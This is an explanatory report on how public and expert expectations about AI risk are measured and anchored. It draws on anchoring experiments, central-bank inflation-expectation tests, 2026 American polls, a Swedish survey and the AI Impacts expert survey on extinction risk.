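# Public and expert expectations about AI risk, and how they become anchored

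## What does it mean for an expectation to be anchored?

Expectations about AI risk are people's beliefs about how soon powerful artificial intelligence will arrive, what it will do, and how likely it is to end in disaster. Pollsters collect these beliefs from the general public, and research groups collect them from AI specialists and people with a track record in forecasting. Research in psychology and monetary economics helps explain why such beliefs change or stay the same, but the two fields use "anchored" in nearly opposite senses. In psychology, an anchored estimate is one that has shifted too easily toward an irrelevant number, while in monetary economics, an anchored expectation is one that hardly changes when news arrives.

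*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a spring 2026 survey that asked the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The panel includes AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people chosen for their accuracy on short-range forecasting questions. AGI roughly means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, but the survey used a stricter definition, a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year this would happen if it does.

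Suppose one panelist gave an 80 percent chance of AGI this century and a date of 2050, as the median expert did. If 2050 is the panelist's median date assuming AGI does arrive this century, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent, not 50 percent.

That answer is an expectation, meaning a belief about what will happen and when, stated as a probability, a date or a likely outcome. A forecast of when AI will reach a certain level of capability is a timeline, and it means little unless that level is defined. In *High-level machine intelligence*, the research group GovAI had earlier asked Americans how likely it was that machines could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median human is a lower bar than a 90th-percentile professional, so one person could give the two surveys quite different timelines without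 contradicting themselves.

Concern and policy preferences are different from expectations. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults by the polling firm Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had separate parts on timeline and probability, benefits and risks, and how to govern development. Other surveys separate them less clearly. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) found that 47.9 percent of American adults in 2023 agreed that "AI is likely to cause human extinction", and that 63 percent supported banning smarter-than-human AI. Support for a ban is plainly a preference, but the extinction item is harder to classify. It sounds like an expectation, but it has no date or percentage, and someone can agree with it mainly to express worry. In the same survey, 57.2 percent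 agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI systems. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so some people apparently agreed with both statements.

Extinction risk, strictly defined, is the probability that AI causes human extinction by a stated date. Someone can estimate it at 2 percent and still be very worried, because the expected number of deaths is large. So a rise in concern is weak evidence that anyone's expectation has changed.

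### A number seen beforehand

The psychological sense of anchoring became famous in 1974, when Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* described how people who start an estimate from an initial value typically adjust too little, so different starting points lead to different answers. In the best-known demonstration, subjects watched experimenters spin a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 percent among people who started from 10 and 45 percent among those who started from 65. Subjects had seen the number come from a wheel, so they had no reason to think it meant anything, and paying them for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

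People can also anchor on a number they produce themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product written on the blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Presumably each group multiplied the first few numbers, ran out of time, and adjusted the partial result upward by too little.

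The wheel experiment has held up. Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, put a version of it to 2,058 Americans, though without the wheel. Some participants had to say whether the UN has more or fewer than 65 African member countries, and others whether it has more or fewer than 12. Then everyone guessed the number, which is in fact 54. The mean guess was 48.22 after the high anchor and 26.36 after the low one. To express the pull as a single figure, divide the gap between the guesses by the gap between the anchors:

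(48.22 − 26.36) ÷ (65 − 12) = 0.41

Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring index. It would be 0 if people ignored the anchor and 1 if they repeated it. The index for the wheel experiment, calculated from medians, is 0.36.

The 0.41 is imprecise. The test statistic that Toubia and colleagues report (t = 4.57) implies a standard error of almost 5 countries on the difference, which puts the index anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.59. Participants could type any number they liked, and a few wild guesses would be enough to cause this much error. Three weeks later, the same people answered the same question with the same anchors. The means were 50.82 and 32.02, which gave a much tighter estimate of 0.35, with a range of roughly 0.30 to 0.41. A question about the height of the tallest redwood, with anchors of 1,000 and 85 feet, produced a larger index of 0.74. The size of the effect depends on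 the question, so there is no universal anchoring constant to apply to questions about AI.

Anchoring depends especially on whether people know the answer. Toubia and colleagues also built "digital twins", language models prompted to answer as particular participants would. When asked how many African countries there are, 98.8 percent of the twins answered 54, and the anchor had no effect. The twins did show anchoring on the redwood question. Nobody knows the date of AGI, which suggests that estimates of it are susceptible to anchoring.

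Anchoring affects forecasts as well as answers to trivia questions. In *Fooling with facts*, Yasseri and Reher (2019) ran an experiment inside a mobile game whose players predict real events, such as flight times and share prices, for points and prizes. Players could unlock a hint, which was randomly either a high or a low figure, for instance the longest or the shortest duration of the same flight over a ten-day period. Across 549 players the mean anchoring index was 0.61. Some of this influence was surely reasonable, since the hints were true and relevant and the players had chosen to unlock them. But on twelve further questions, the researchers replaced the facts with invented predictions from a supposed member of the game's staff, and these pulled players' answers further than the true figures did. Players with a good record before the experiment were not significantly more resistant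 than players with a poor one.

An invented forecast with a name attached is fairly similar to what people see in headlines about AI. Whether estimates of extinction risk are anchored in the same way is a question for later evidence, but the general mechanism is a good reason to check.

A survey question can contain an anchor. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each quantity, people named a value they were 90 percent sure was too low, or one they were 90 percent sure was too high. A second group saw the median of those values and gave the odds that it was too low or too high. Unbiased answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median answer was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people asked for the odds on a given value start from that value, or from fifty-fifty, and don't adjust enough. GovAI's format, with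 fixed horizons of 10, 20 and 50 years, resembles the second group's task, while the Forecasting Research Institute's request for a year is more like the first group's.

### A belief that news barely moves

Economists began using the word "anchored" to describe expectations about inflation. If workers and firms expect prices to rise quickly, they ask for higher wages and set higher prices, and inflation follows. Central banks therefore want the public's long-run expectation to remain stable through short-run shocks. Bernanke (2007), in *Inflation Expectations and Inflation Forecasting*, a speech he gave as chairman of the US Federal Reserve, defined "anchored" as "relatively insensitive to incoming data". For example, when inflation runs above people's long-run expectation for a short time, that expectation is well anchored if they leave it roughly unchanged and poorly anchored if they raise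 it considerably.

There is a close parallel with AI. The Quinnipiac University Poll, in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that a slight majority of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. Whether their expectations are anchored in Bernanke's sense depends on how much this surprise changed their beliefs about the 2040s, which the poll result alone doesn't show.

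Bernanke's definition leaves open how to measure insensitivity, and economists have not settled the matter. Kumar, Afrouzi and colleagues (2015), in *Inflation Targeting Does Not Anchor Inflation Expectations*, note that no widely agreed definition exists, and so they test five. Their subjects were managers of firms in New Zealand, which pioneered inflation targeting in 1989 and so ought to be the easiest place in the world to find anchored expectations. The tests, with what the managers' answers showed, are these:

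1. Average beliefs should be close to the central bank's target. In late 2013 recorded inflation was 1.5 percent and professional forecasters expected 2.0 percent over the coming year. The managers expected 5.3.
2. Beliefs should not be too dispersed across people. The standard deviation of the managers' forecasts was 3.1 percentage points, against 0.2 for the professionals. When the question was about the next five to ten years, about a fifth of managers said 2 percent, in line with the target, but another fifth said 5 percent and another fifth said something between 5 and 10.
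3. People should be confident in their own forecasts. Kumar and colleagues had managers spread probabilities over a range of inflation rates, and the typical spread had a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, which is a lot when the target itself is about 2.
4. Revisions should be small. Managers commonly changed their one-year forecasts by 5 points or more between rounds of the survey, in a period when New Zealand's inflation was stable.
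5. Long-run expectations should have little to do with short-run ones. If a manager expects one more point of inflation next year, the long-run forecast should rise by perhaps 0.1 to 0.2 points. It rose by 0.70.

The managers' expectations met none of the five criteria. In the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's own survey, however, expectations were only slightly above actual inflation for much of the targeting period. Kumar and colleagues object that the survey's respondents come mainly from finance and business services and from very large firms. That objection seems right, so any claim that expectations are anchored has to specify whose expectations it means.

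Each definition on the list sets a tolerance, ε, and requires beliefs to stay within ε of some reference point. For closeness, the reference point is the official target, which none of the other definitions use. For dispersion, it is the average belief in the group. For confidence, it is the person's own central forecast, and for revisions, it is what the same person believed last time. The fifth definition requires people to agree more and more closely as the horizon lengthens.

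Most managers thought the Reserve Bank could control inflation, so distrust doesn't seem to explain why their expectations weren't anchored. But very few could name the bank's target, and only 30 percent could pick out its governor from four options. In a separate experiment that Kumar and colleagues describe, managers who learned the target revised their forecasts toward it, especially if they had been very uncertain beforehand.

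### How far does a belief move?

"Relatively insensitive" calls for a number. The usual way to get one is to write the new belief as the old belief plus some share of the distance to the new information:

posterior = prior + a × (signal − prior)

The prior is what a person believes beforehand, the signal is the fact or forecast they then see, and the posterior is what they believe afterward. The learning rate, a, is the share of the gap between prior and signal that they close. If someone thinks AGI is 50 years away, reads an expert forecast of 5 years, and then says 41, they have closed 9 years of a 45-year gap, so a = 9 ÷ 45 = 0.2. A learning rate of 0 would mean they ignored the forecast, and 1 would mean they adopted it.

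A low learning rate is not necessarily a mistake. In the standard Bayesian version, where both the prior and the signal have bell-shaped uncertainty around them, the right value is

a = (prior variance) ÷ (prior variance + signal variance)

If our reader's prior has a standard deviation of 10 years and they think the expert's forecast has one of 20 years, then a = 100 ÷ (100 + 400), which is 0.2 again. Moving from 50 to 41 was therefore right, given how uncertain they thought their own estimate and the expert's were. Had their prior been as uncertain as the forecast, a would have been 0.5 and they should have moved to 27.5. The formula expresses Bernanke's point that people who are confident in their current estimate give new information little weight. It also fits the New Zealand managers who moved most because they had been least sure.

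But the formula depends only on the ratio of the two uncertainties. A reader who is very sure of their own view and a reader who thinks experts are guessing can both come out at 0.2, even though anyone trying to inform them faces a different problem in each case. Telling them apart requires asking people how sure they are and how much they trust the source.

A learning rate depends on the scale used to measure it. Going from 50 years to 41 closes a fifth of the gap in years, but only about 9 percent of it on a logarithmic scale, which treats halving the wait as the same step wherever it starts. People's answers can also change without new information. In the Twin-2K-500 study, the mean guess of people who saw the low anchor rose from 26.36 to 32.02 in three weeks, with no news about African countries in between. Part of that rise is probably due to wild guesses again, but a before-and-after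 comparison would have counted it all as learning. Information experiments deal with this by giving the signal to a random part of the sample and comparing their later beliefs with everyone else's.

The learning rate, *a*, and the anchoring index are the same quantity. If two groups with the same prior see different numbers, their posteriors will differ by *a* times the difference between the numbers, and dividing by that difference gives *a*. So if an experimenter shows one group a forecast of 5 years and another a forecast of 30, and finds an index of 0.4, the index alone doesn't show whether people learned sensibly from an expert or were swayed by an arbitrary number, such as one from a wheel of fortune. The two cases differ in whether the number carried any information and, more practically, in whether the change lasts once people no longer see the number.

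This also means that the same person can show both numerical anchoring and anchored expectations. Their answer can shift toward a figure mentioned in the questionnaire while their belief stays the same.

### Inflation has a target and AI has none

Inflation-targeting central banks announce a target and use interest rates to push inflation toward it. Insensitivity to news can therefore be a virtue in this setting. A shopper who still expects 2 percent inflation after a jump in petrol prices is relying, knowingly or not, on a central bank whose job is to bring inflation back to 2 percent. The expectation also helps bring inflation to that level, because people set wages and prices by it.

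No institution has announced a date for AGI and committed to making it arrive then. Expectations may affect AI a little, through investment or regulation, but nothing pulls the arrival date toward what the public believes. A person can hold the same timeline for twenty years, feel sure of it, agree with all their neighbors, and be wrong by decades. Even with inflation, Bernanke says more stable expectations can be good or bad depending on whether they are near price stability. With AI, nobody knows which timeline expectations should be near.

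So closeness to a target can't show whether expectations about AI are anchored. Surveys of AI opinion often compare the public with experts, but closeness to the expert median measures the distance between two groups. It would measure error only if the experts were right, and they are far from sure when AGI will arrive. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, even assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, experts put a 25 percent probability on its arriving by 2039 and reach 75 percent only by 2065.

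The dispersion of forecasts can be calculated for AI as it is for inflation, but it is less informative. Agreement on 2 percent inflation suggests that people have heard of the central bank's target. Agreement that AGI will arrive in 2050 could come from good shared evidence or from one widely reported number, which would be numerical anchoring across a population.

Confidence carries over well if the survey collects a range as well as a best guess. It also matters for communication because the updating formula predicts that people with wide ranges will revise their estimates most when they hear something new.

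Of the signs that an expectation is anchored, small revisions are the closest to Bernanke's original meaning and the easiest to apply to AI. Measuring revisions requires asking the same people again, as the Forecasting Research Institute did after nine months with a question about AI's impact on society. If someone asked about an AI timeline says "50 years" in both 2016 and 2026, the answer looks stable, but the predicted date has moved from 2066 to 2076. An expectation about AI can only count as anchored with respect to a fixed event or date, so researchers need to convert answers given as years from now into calendar dates before comparing them.

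The link between short-run and long-run beliefs can be measured as easily for AI as for inflation, but for AI a strong link may be reasonable. A bad quarter for inflation should barely change forecasts for ten years out, because the central bank will act in the meantime, so a strong link is a sign of trouble. AI capabilities mostly accumulate, so a short-run surprise can be evidence about the long run. In its spring 2026 survey, the Institute also asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of that year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR had measured a new model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. Someone who shortened their AGI timeline on hearing that would fail the test Kumar and colleagues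 set for the managers, but might well be reasoning correctly.

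## What does the public expect from AI?

In 2026 polls, most American adults said they were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only about a quarter of voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Neither figure gives a probability or a date. The most useful survey on dates is Swedish and two years old.

### American polls in the fall of 2026

Several American pollsters asked about AI in September 2026, when it was getting heavy news coverage. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for slower development of advanced AI, President Trump was dismissing warnings about existential risk, and newspapers were reporting on "rogue" AI agents.

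The firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on September 13–15. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk "significant", and 26 percent called it moderate. In total, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk. Common Dreams used that figure in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), although respondents rated the risk, not their fear of it.

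A Quinnipiac University Poll of adults nationwide, released on September 30, found that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Fourteen percent were not so concerned, and 11 percent were not concerned at all. In their day-to-day lives, 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34 percent expected more good than harm.

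CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* (September 18, 2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Pessimism outweighed optimism overall, though people were hopeful about scientific advances and wanted to slow AI development rather than stop it.

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, 8 percent said too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults online and by phone on September 24–28, drawing them from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling.

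The most direct measure of expected extinction predates the September news. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

| Source | When | Who | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released September 30 | US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
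| The Express Tribune, on the Politico poll | September 13–15 | 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Jain | May 29–June 3 | 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

### Why the percentages don't line up

Someone who thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI eventually kills everyone would probably say they were concerned. They might well call the risk moderate, since 10 percent is high for the end of the world, but they wouldn't say extinction was likely. This person counts toward the 73 percent and the 63 percent but not the 27 percent. A public whose views never changed could therefore produce all three results, so the gaps between them are not evidence that opinion shifted over the summer.

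Verbal answers also hide differences in the probabilities people have in mind. One person's "moderate" risk may be 1 percent and another's 40 percent. Quinnipiac hedged its phrase twice, with "could" and "potentially", so even someone who put the odds at one in a thousand could reasonably accept it.

"Concerned" is also ambiguous. When a pollster asks people how concerned they are about AI ending humanity, some may report how worried they feel given how likely they think it is. Others may report how bad it would be, so they could answer "very concerned" even if they think it almost impossible.

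Fewer people say they are concerned about AI when "concerned" is one of several words they can choose. YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens, between March 31 and April 2, to select any words from a list that described their feelings about advances in AI. 54 percent chose "cautious," 47 percent "concerned" and 38 percent "skeptical." It would be strange if more Americans were concerned about AI threatening human survival (73 percent) than about advances in AI (47 percent). News between the two polls may explain some of the difference, but much of it probably comes from the question format. Someone who ticks "cautious" may feel they have covered their worry, whereas a direct question makes them pick a level of concern.

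Stated concern doesn't obey the rules of probability either. In March 2026, 41 percent of Americans told YouGov they were very or somewhat concerned that a technology would end the human race. AI is a technology, so the chance that some technology ends humanity can't be lower than the chance that AI does. Yet when YouGov asked 20,810 adults about AI specifically in 2023, 46 percent were concerned. Naming AI probably brings to mind a particular story that the phrase "a technology" doesn't.

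Polls give more similar results when they ask similar questions, as they have about the pace of AI development. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63 percent for February, a YouGov poll (2026) found 71 percent in May, and AP-NORC found 64 percent in September. The answer options still affect the results. In Pew's survey, 16 percent said they were not sure, and among everyone else the "too quickly" share was 63 ÷ 84, or 75 percent. Hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll fell outside its three main answers. "Too fast" is also a judgment about how AI ought to develop, which someone can hold whether they expect AGI in 2030 or never.

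The partisan divide changes with the question too. In the Politico poll, 70 percent of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60 percent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, a fairly small gap. The gap is larger in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), where 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious". AP-NORC found that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreed that AI is developing too quickly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* found that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, a divide that did not exist in 2023.

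### What Swedes expect, and when

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society*, asked about expectations much more directly. They invited a random sample of 4,046 Swedish adults to take a survey, online or on paper, between June and October 2024, and 1,026 completed it. For each of six scenarios, people said whether AI development would lead to it, and those who said it would then chose a period, from less than one year to more than 20.

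Two scenarios concern very advanced AI. The first, which serves as the survey's version of AGI, is "computers or robots that can perform all types of jobs as well as humans". The second is "superintelligent machines that become impossible for humans to control". The other four are very large changes in unemployment, democracy, living standards and medicine. Adding up the finer time brackets gives these shares, in percent:

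| Scenario | Within 10 years | 11–20 years | Over 20 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical advances | 57.3 | 21.2 | 4.1 | 17.4 |
| Major increase in unemployment | 27.8 | 11.0 | 2.1 | 59.1 |
| Major improvement in living standards | 20.2 | 16.4 | 3.7 | 59.7 |
| Major deterioration of democracy | 27.8 | 9.5 | 1.4 | 61.3 |
| Uncontrollable superintelligence | 9.5 | 13.7 | 10.8 | 66.1 |
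| AI that does all jobs as well as humans | 13.1 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 71.6 |

Medical progress was the only one of the six that most Swedes expected to happen at all. In 2024, the typical Swede thought AGI would never arrive.

Fors Connolly and colleagues summarize the AGI timeline as beyond 20 years, but of the 28 percent of respondents who expected AGI, only about a fifth chose "more than 20 years", and the median answer was in the 11–15 year bracket, roughly 2035 to 2039. The sample looks more like two groups, a large one that doesn't expect AGI and a smaller one that expects it fairly soon, than a public that puts AGI far in the future.

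More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence (33.9 percent) than AI that can do every job (28.4 percent), even though a superintelligent machine ought to be able to do any job. Some respondents were perhaps inconsistent. But "all types of jobs" includes plumbing, nursing and the priesthood, and a person could expect a machine to outwit every government and still doubt that it will ever do some of these jobs well. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that their job-based wording made people more skeptical, because AI researchers also give much later dates when asked about occupations.

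Yes-or-no answers provide little information about probabilities. Suppose the 33.9 percent who answered "will" put the chance of uncontrollable superintelligence at 50 percent or more, and the 66.1 percent who answered "will not" put it at 50 percent or less. The average probability could then be anywhere from about 17 percent (0.339 × 0.5) to about 67 percent (0.339 + 0.661 × 0.5). It is just as hard to estimate an extinction risk from the finding that 27 percent of American voters think extinction is likely.

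Does belief in runaway AI stand alone, or does it come with a generally gloomy view? Fors Connolly and colleagues looked for groups of people with similar answers, using a statistical method called latent class analysis, and settled on three:

- Optimists, 46.7 percent of the sample, nearly all expected medical advances and mostly expected better living standards. Only 11 percent of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence.
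- Ambivalents, 42.2 percent, also mostly expected medical advances, but 70 percent of them expected mass unemployment, 69 percent a deterioration of democracy and 65 percent uncontrollable superintelligence.
- Skeptics, 11.2 percent, expected little of anything. A third of them foresaw medical advances, and none foresaw better living standards.

Among the ambivalents, 65 percent expected uncontrollable superintelligence. They account for about 27 of the 34 percent of the sample who expected it, or four-fifths. Most Swedes who expect to lose control of AI also tend to expect it to cause unemployment and harm democracy. They could hold a coherent worldview, or many may have answered each question from one overall feeling about AI. The analysis can't distinguish between these explanations. The number of groups is also partly a choice, since one of the two standard measures of fit favored four.

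People with more education were more likely to be optimists, but education had no detectable relationship with their timelines. Respondents who rated their AI knowledge higher expected uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later (a correlation of 0.14, or about 2 percent of the variation). Three-quarters of the people invited didn't complete the survey, and those who did may have been more interested in AI than the rest.

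### Other countries

King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK on April 16–22, along with 1,000 university students. It asked whether they agreed that AI was positive for humanity and for the UK, and whether it would improve their own life and work. Among male students, 57 percent thought AI would improve their life and 60 percent their work, significantly more than among female students or people who weren't students.

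In Sweden, by contrast, men's odds of being ambivalent rather than optimistic were 1.5 times women's. This may not be a national difference, because students thinking about their own careers and Swedes thinking about democracy are answering different questions.

The closest American match to the Swedish superintelligence question is in the 2023 survey by Anthis and colleagues, where 57.2 percent agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. In Sweden, 66.1 percent said that AI would not lead to uncontrollable superintelligence. The higher Swedish figure may not reflect more faith in human control, since some Swedes presumably gave that answer because they didn't think anyone would ever build such a machine. Bryson Gillette found in the fall of 2025 that a majority of Americans expected superhuman AI to be developed, compared with the 28 percent of Swedes who expected AGI, but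 the American poll came a year later and was worded differently. Until a survey asks the same question in several countries at the same time, there is little evidence that one public is more worried than another about losing control of AI.

### Where catastrophe ranks among the worries

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent of Americans said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more concerned about autonomous AI agents harming it. A third is a large share for a danger that few people had experienced directly.

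People are more concerned about everyday harms than about extinction. In YouGov's March survey about technology in general, 84 percent were concerned about its effect on misinformation, 83 percent about personal privacy, 79 percent about children's development and 76 percent about government surveillance, compared with 41 percent about the end of the human race. People who had worked in the technology industry were about as concerned about extinction as everyone else, at 43 percent. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) describes a similar pattern in an April Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. By 63 to 13 percent, they thought AI hurts privacy more than it helps. The margins were 56 to 21 on job creation and 42 to 27 on the national economy.

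People can apply worries about jobs to their own lives. In Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota, gave job losses, including his own, as his main concern, and pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also brought up *Terminator*. In the poll behind the article, about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to protect workers, and about as many thought the same of keeping AI under human control. Respondents didn't have to choose between the two, so we can't tell much from the poll about which worries them more.

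Few voters treat AI as a top issue, even among those who think it likely to cause extinction. In Jain's poll, 27 percent of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely without ranking AI that high, so about 2 percent did both. That means roughly 7 percent of those who expect extinction treat AI as a top issue, compared with about 5 percent of everyone else. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but the difference is small either way.

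Many people may call extinction "likely" loosely, to mean that AI worries them. Or they may believe it but think it is far off, or doubt that politicians can do anything about it. Limiting people to two issues also makes it hard for AI to be chosen, since it competes with issues like the cost of living. Asking when they expect extinction would help to tell these explanations apart, because a person who expects it in 2150 has good reason to vote on something else.

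In YouGov's 2023 polling, at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. When YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55 percent chose nuclear war, 34 percent climate change and 26 percent a pandemic.

Public expectations about AI are mixed. In a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 69.5 percent expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 percent expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have expected both. Almost half (49.5 percent) disagreed with the claim that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits.

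### How much people say they know

In March 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 14 percent of Americans feel they know a great deal about AI, 31 percent a good amount, 34 percent just some, and 19 percent hardly anything. A little under half feel well informed, about the same share as a year earlier.

Most people have heard about AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 78 percent had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about it. Only 4 percent had come across nothing. In the month before the survey, 22 percent had used or interacted with AI almost every day and 16 percent had not done so at all.

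That last number is hard to reconcile with Quinnipiac's March poll, where 27 percent volunteered that they had never used AI tools, because people who have never used AI can't outnumber those who haven't used it in a month. People probably count things like automatic summaries in search results when asked what they "use or interact with", but think of chatbots when asked about "AI tools". If people differ on what counts as using AI, they probably also have different things in mind when a pollster asks what it will do to humanity.

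Self-rated knowledge is an unreliable measure. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Ognyanova, one of the researchers, concluded from it that using AI seems to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge. Confident people may also be quicker to use AI. Either way, some of the 45 percent who feel well informed may be reporting how comfortable they are with a chatbot, and that comfort tells them very little about when AGI will arrive.

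## What do experts expect, and how accurate have they been?

The typical AI researcher puts the chance that AI wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity at about 5 percent. The typical superforecaster thinks the chance of AI causing human extinction this century is less than half a percent. Both groups have underestimated how fast AI would improve, but their records so far don't show whose estimate of extinction risk is more accurate.

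Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, so the experts who forecast it are all experts in other subjects. Machine-learning researchers know how AI systems work, while economists know more about how quickly firms adopt a technology and policy researchers about how governments respond to one. Staff at AI companies see models before the public does. Superforecasters may know little about AI, but they have a record of accurate short-range forecasts, which the others usually lack.

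Estimates vary a lot between these groups. In September 2026 a senior researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10 percent, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Leaders in AI safety who answered a survey in February 2026 gave a median of 25 percent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. But people who already think AI might kill everyone are more likely to go into AI safety, so high estimates from that field partly reflect who joins it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* (2026), foreign policy experts agreed on little about AI in 2035 except that governments are failing to keep up with it.

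### The survey behind the 5 percent

The best-known figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 wave. The team invited everyone they could find contact details for who had published in any of six leading AI venues the year before. Of the roughly 20,000 people invited, 2,778 took part. Most questions went to a random subset of participants, which kept the survey short and let the team test different wordings.

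"Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI" surveyed researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", its version of AGI, which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave this a 50 percent chance by 2047, but a similar question about occupations instead of tasks put the 50 percent date at 2116.

On extinction, each respondent saw one of three questions. All three asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they named different causes or time limits:

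| Cause and time limit | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the group's answers can't all be careful estimates of the same risk.

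On the first question, the mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Half of the respondents said 5 percent or less, so for the overall mean to reach 16.2, the other half must have averaged at least 27.4 percent (2 × 16.2 − 5). The 5 percent median describes the typical researcher but leaves out a large group who think the danger is several times greater, and hardly anyone's estimate is close to the 16 percent mean.

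Every respondent also had to divide 100 percent among possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, was again 5 percent, but the mean was only 9 percent. Most respondents (68.3 percent) thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of this group gave at least 5 percent to extremely bad ones.

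Like the public, the researchers were more likely to worry about other harms. Asked about the next thirty years, 86 percent said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, 73 percent said the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control people, and 71 percent about worsening inequality.

In January 2024, newspapers reported the results as a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* is one of the critical replies. The headlines left out the second half of the question, which covered disempowerment. A respondent who expects people to survive under the permanent rule of machines should count that as disempowerment, and nobody knows how much of the 5 percent is literal extinction. Grace has since conceded that the fraction may be low and that reducing the question to extinction can mislead.

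### Would the other 85 percent have answered differently?

About 15 percent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took the survey. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the 5 percent figure would be too high. Grace answered this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

At least 95 percent of respondents answered some version of each extinction question. Only about a quarter answered the version about the next 100 years because the versions were randomly assigned, but some critics thought that most respondents had skipped the questions. The response rate was also normal for a survey with such a long invitation list, and a similar survey of AI researchers got only 4 percent, but a normal response rate can still leave a biased sample.

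Grace's evidence on bias is better. The invitation gave the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. Only about 15 percent of the people who opened the survey and looked at questions left without answering any, and they could not have seen extinction mentioned before the third page. Of those who started answering, 95 percent reached the end. Grace also worked out a worst case, in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the question was among the least worried. The true median would then be the 45th percentile of the answers given, which is still 5 percent.

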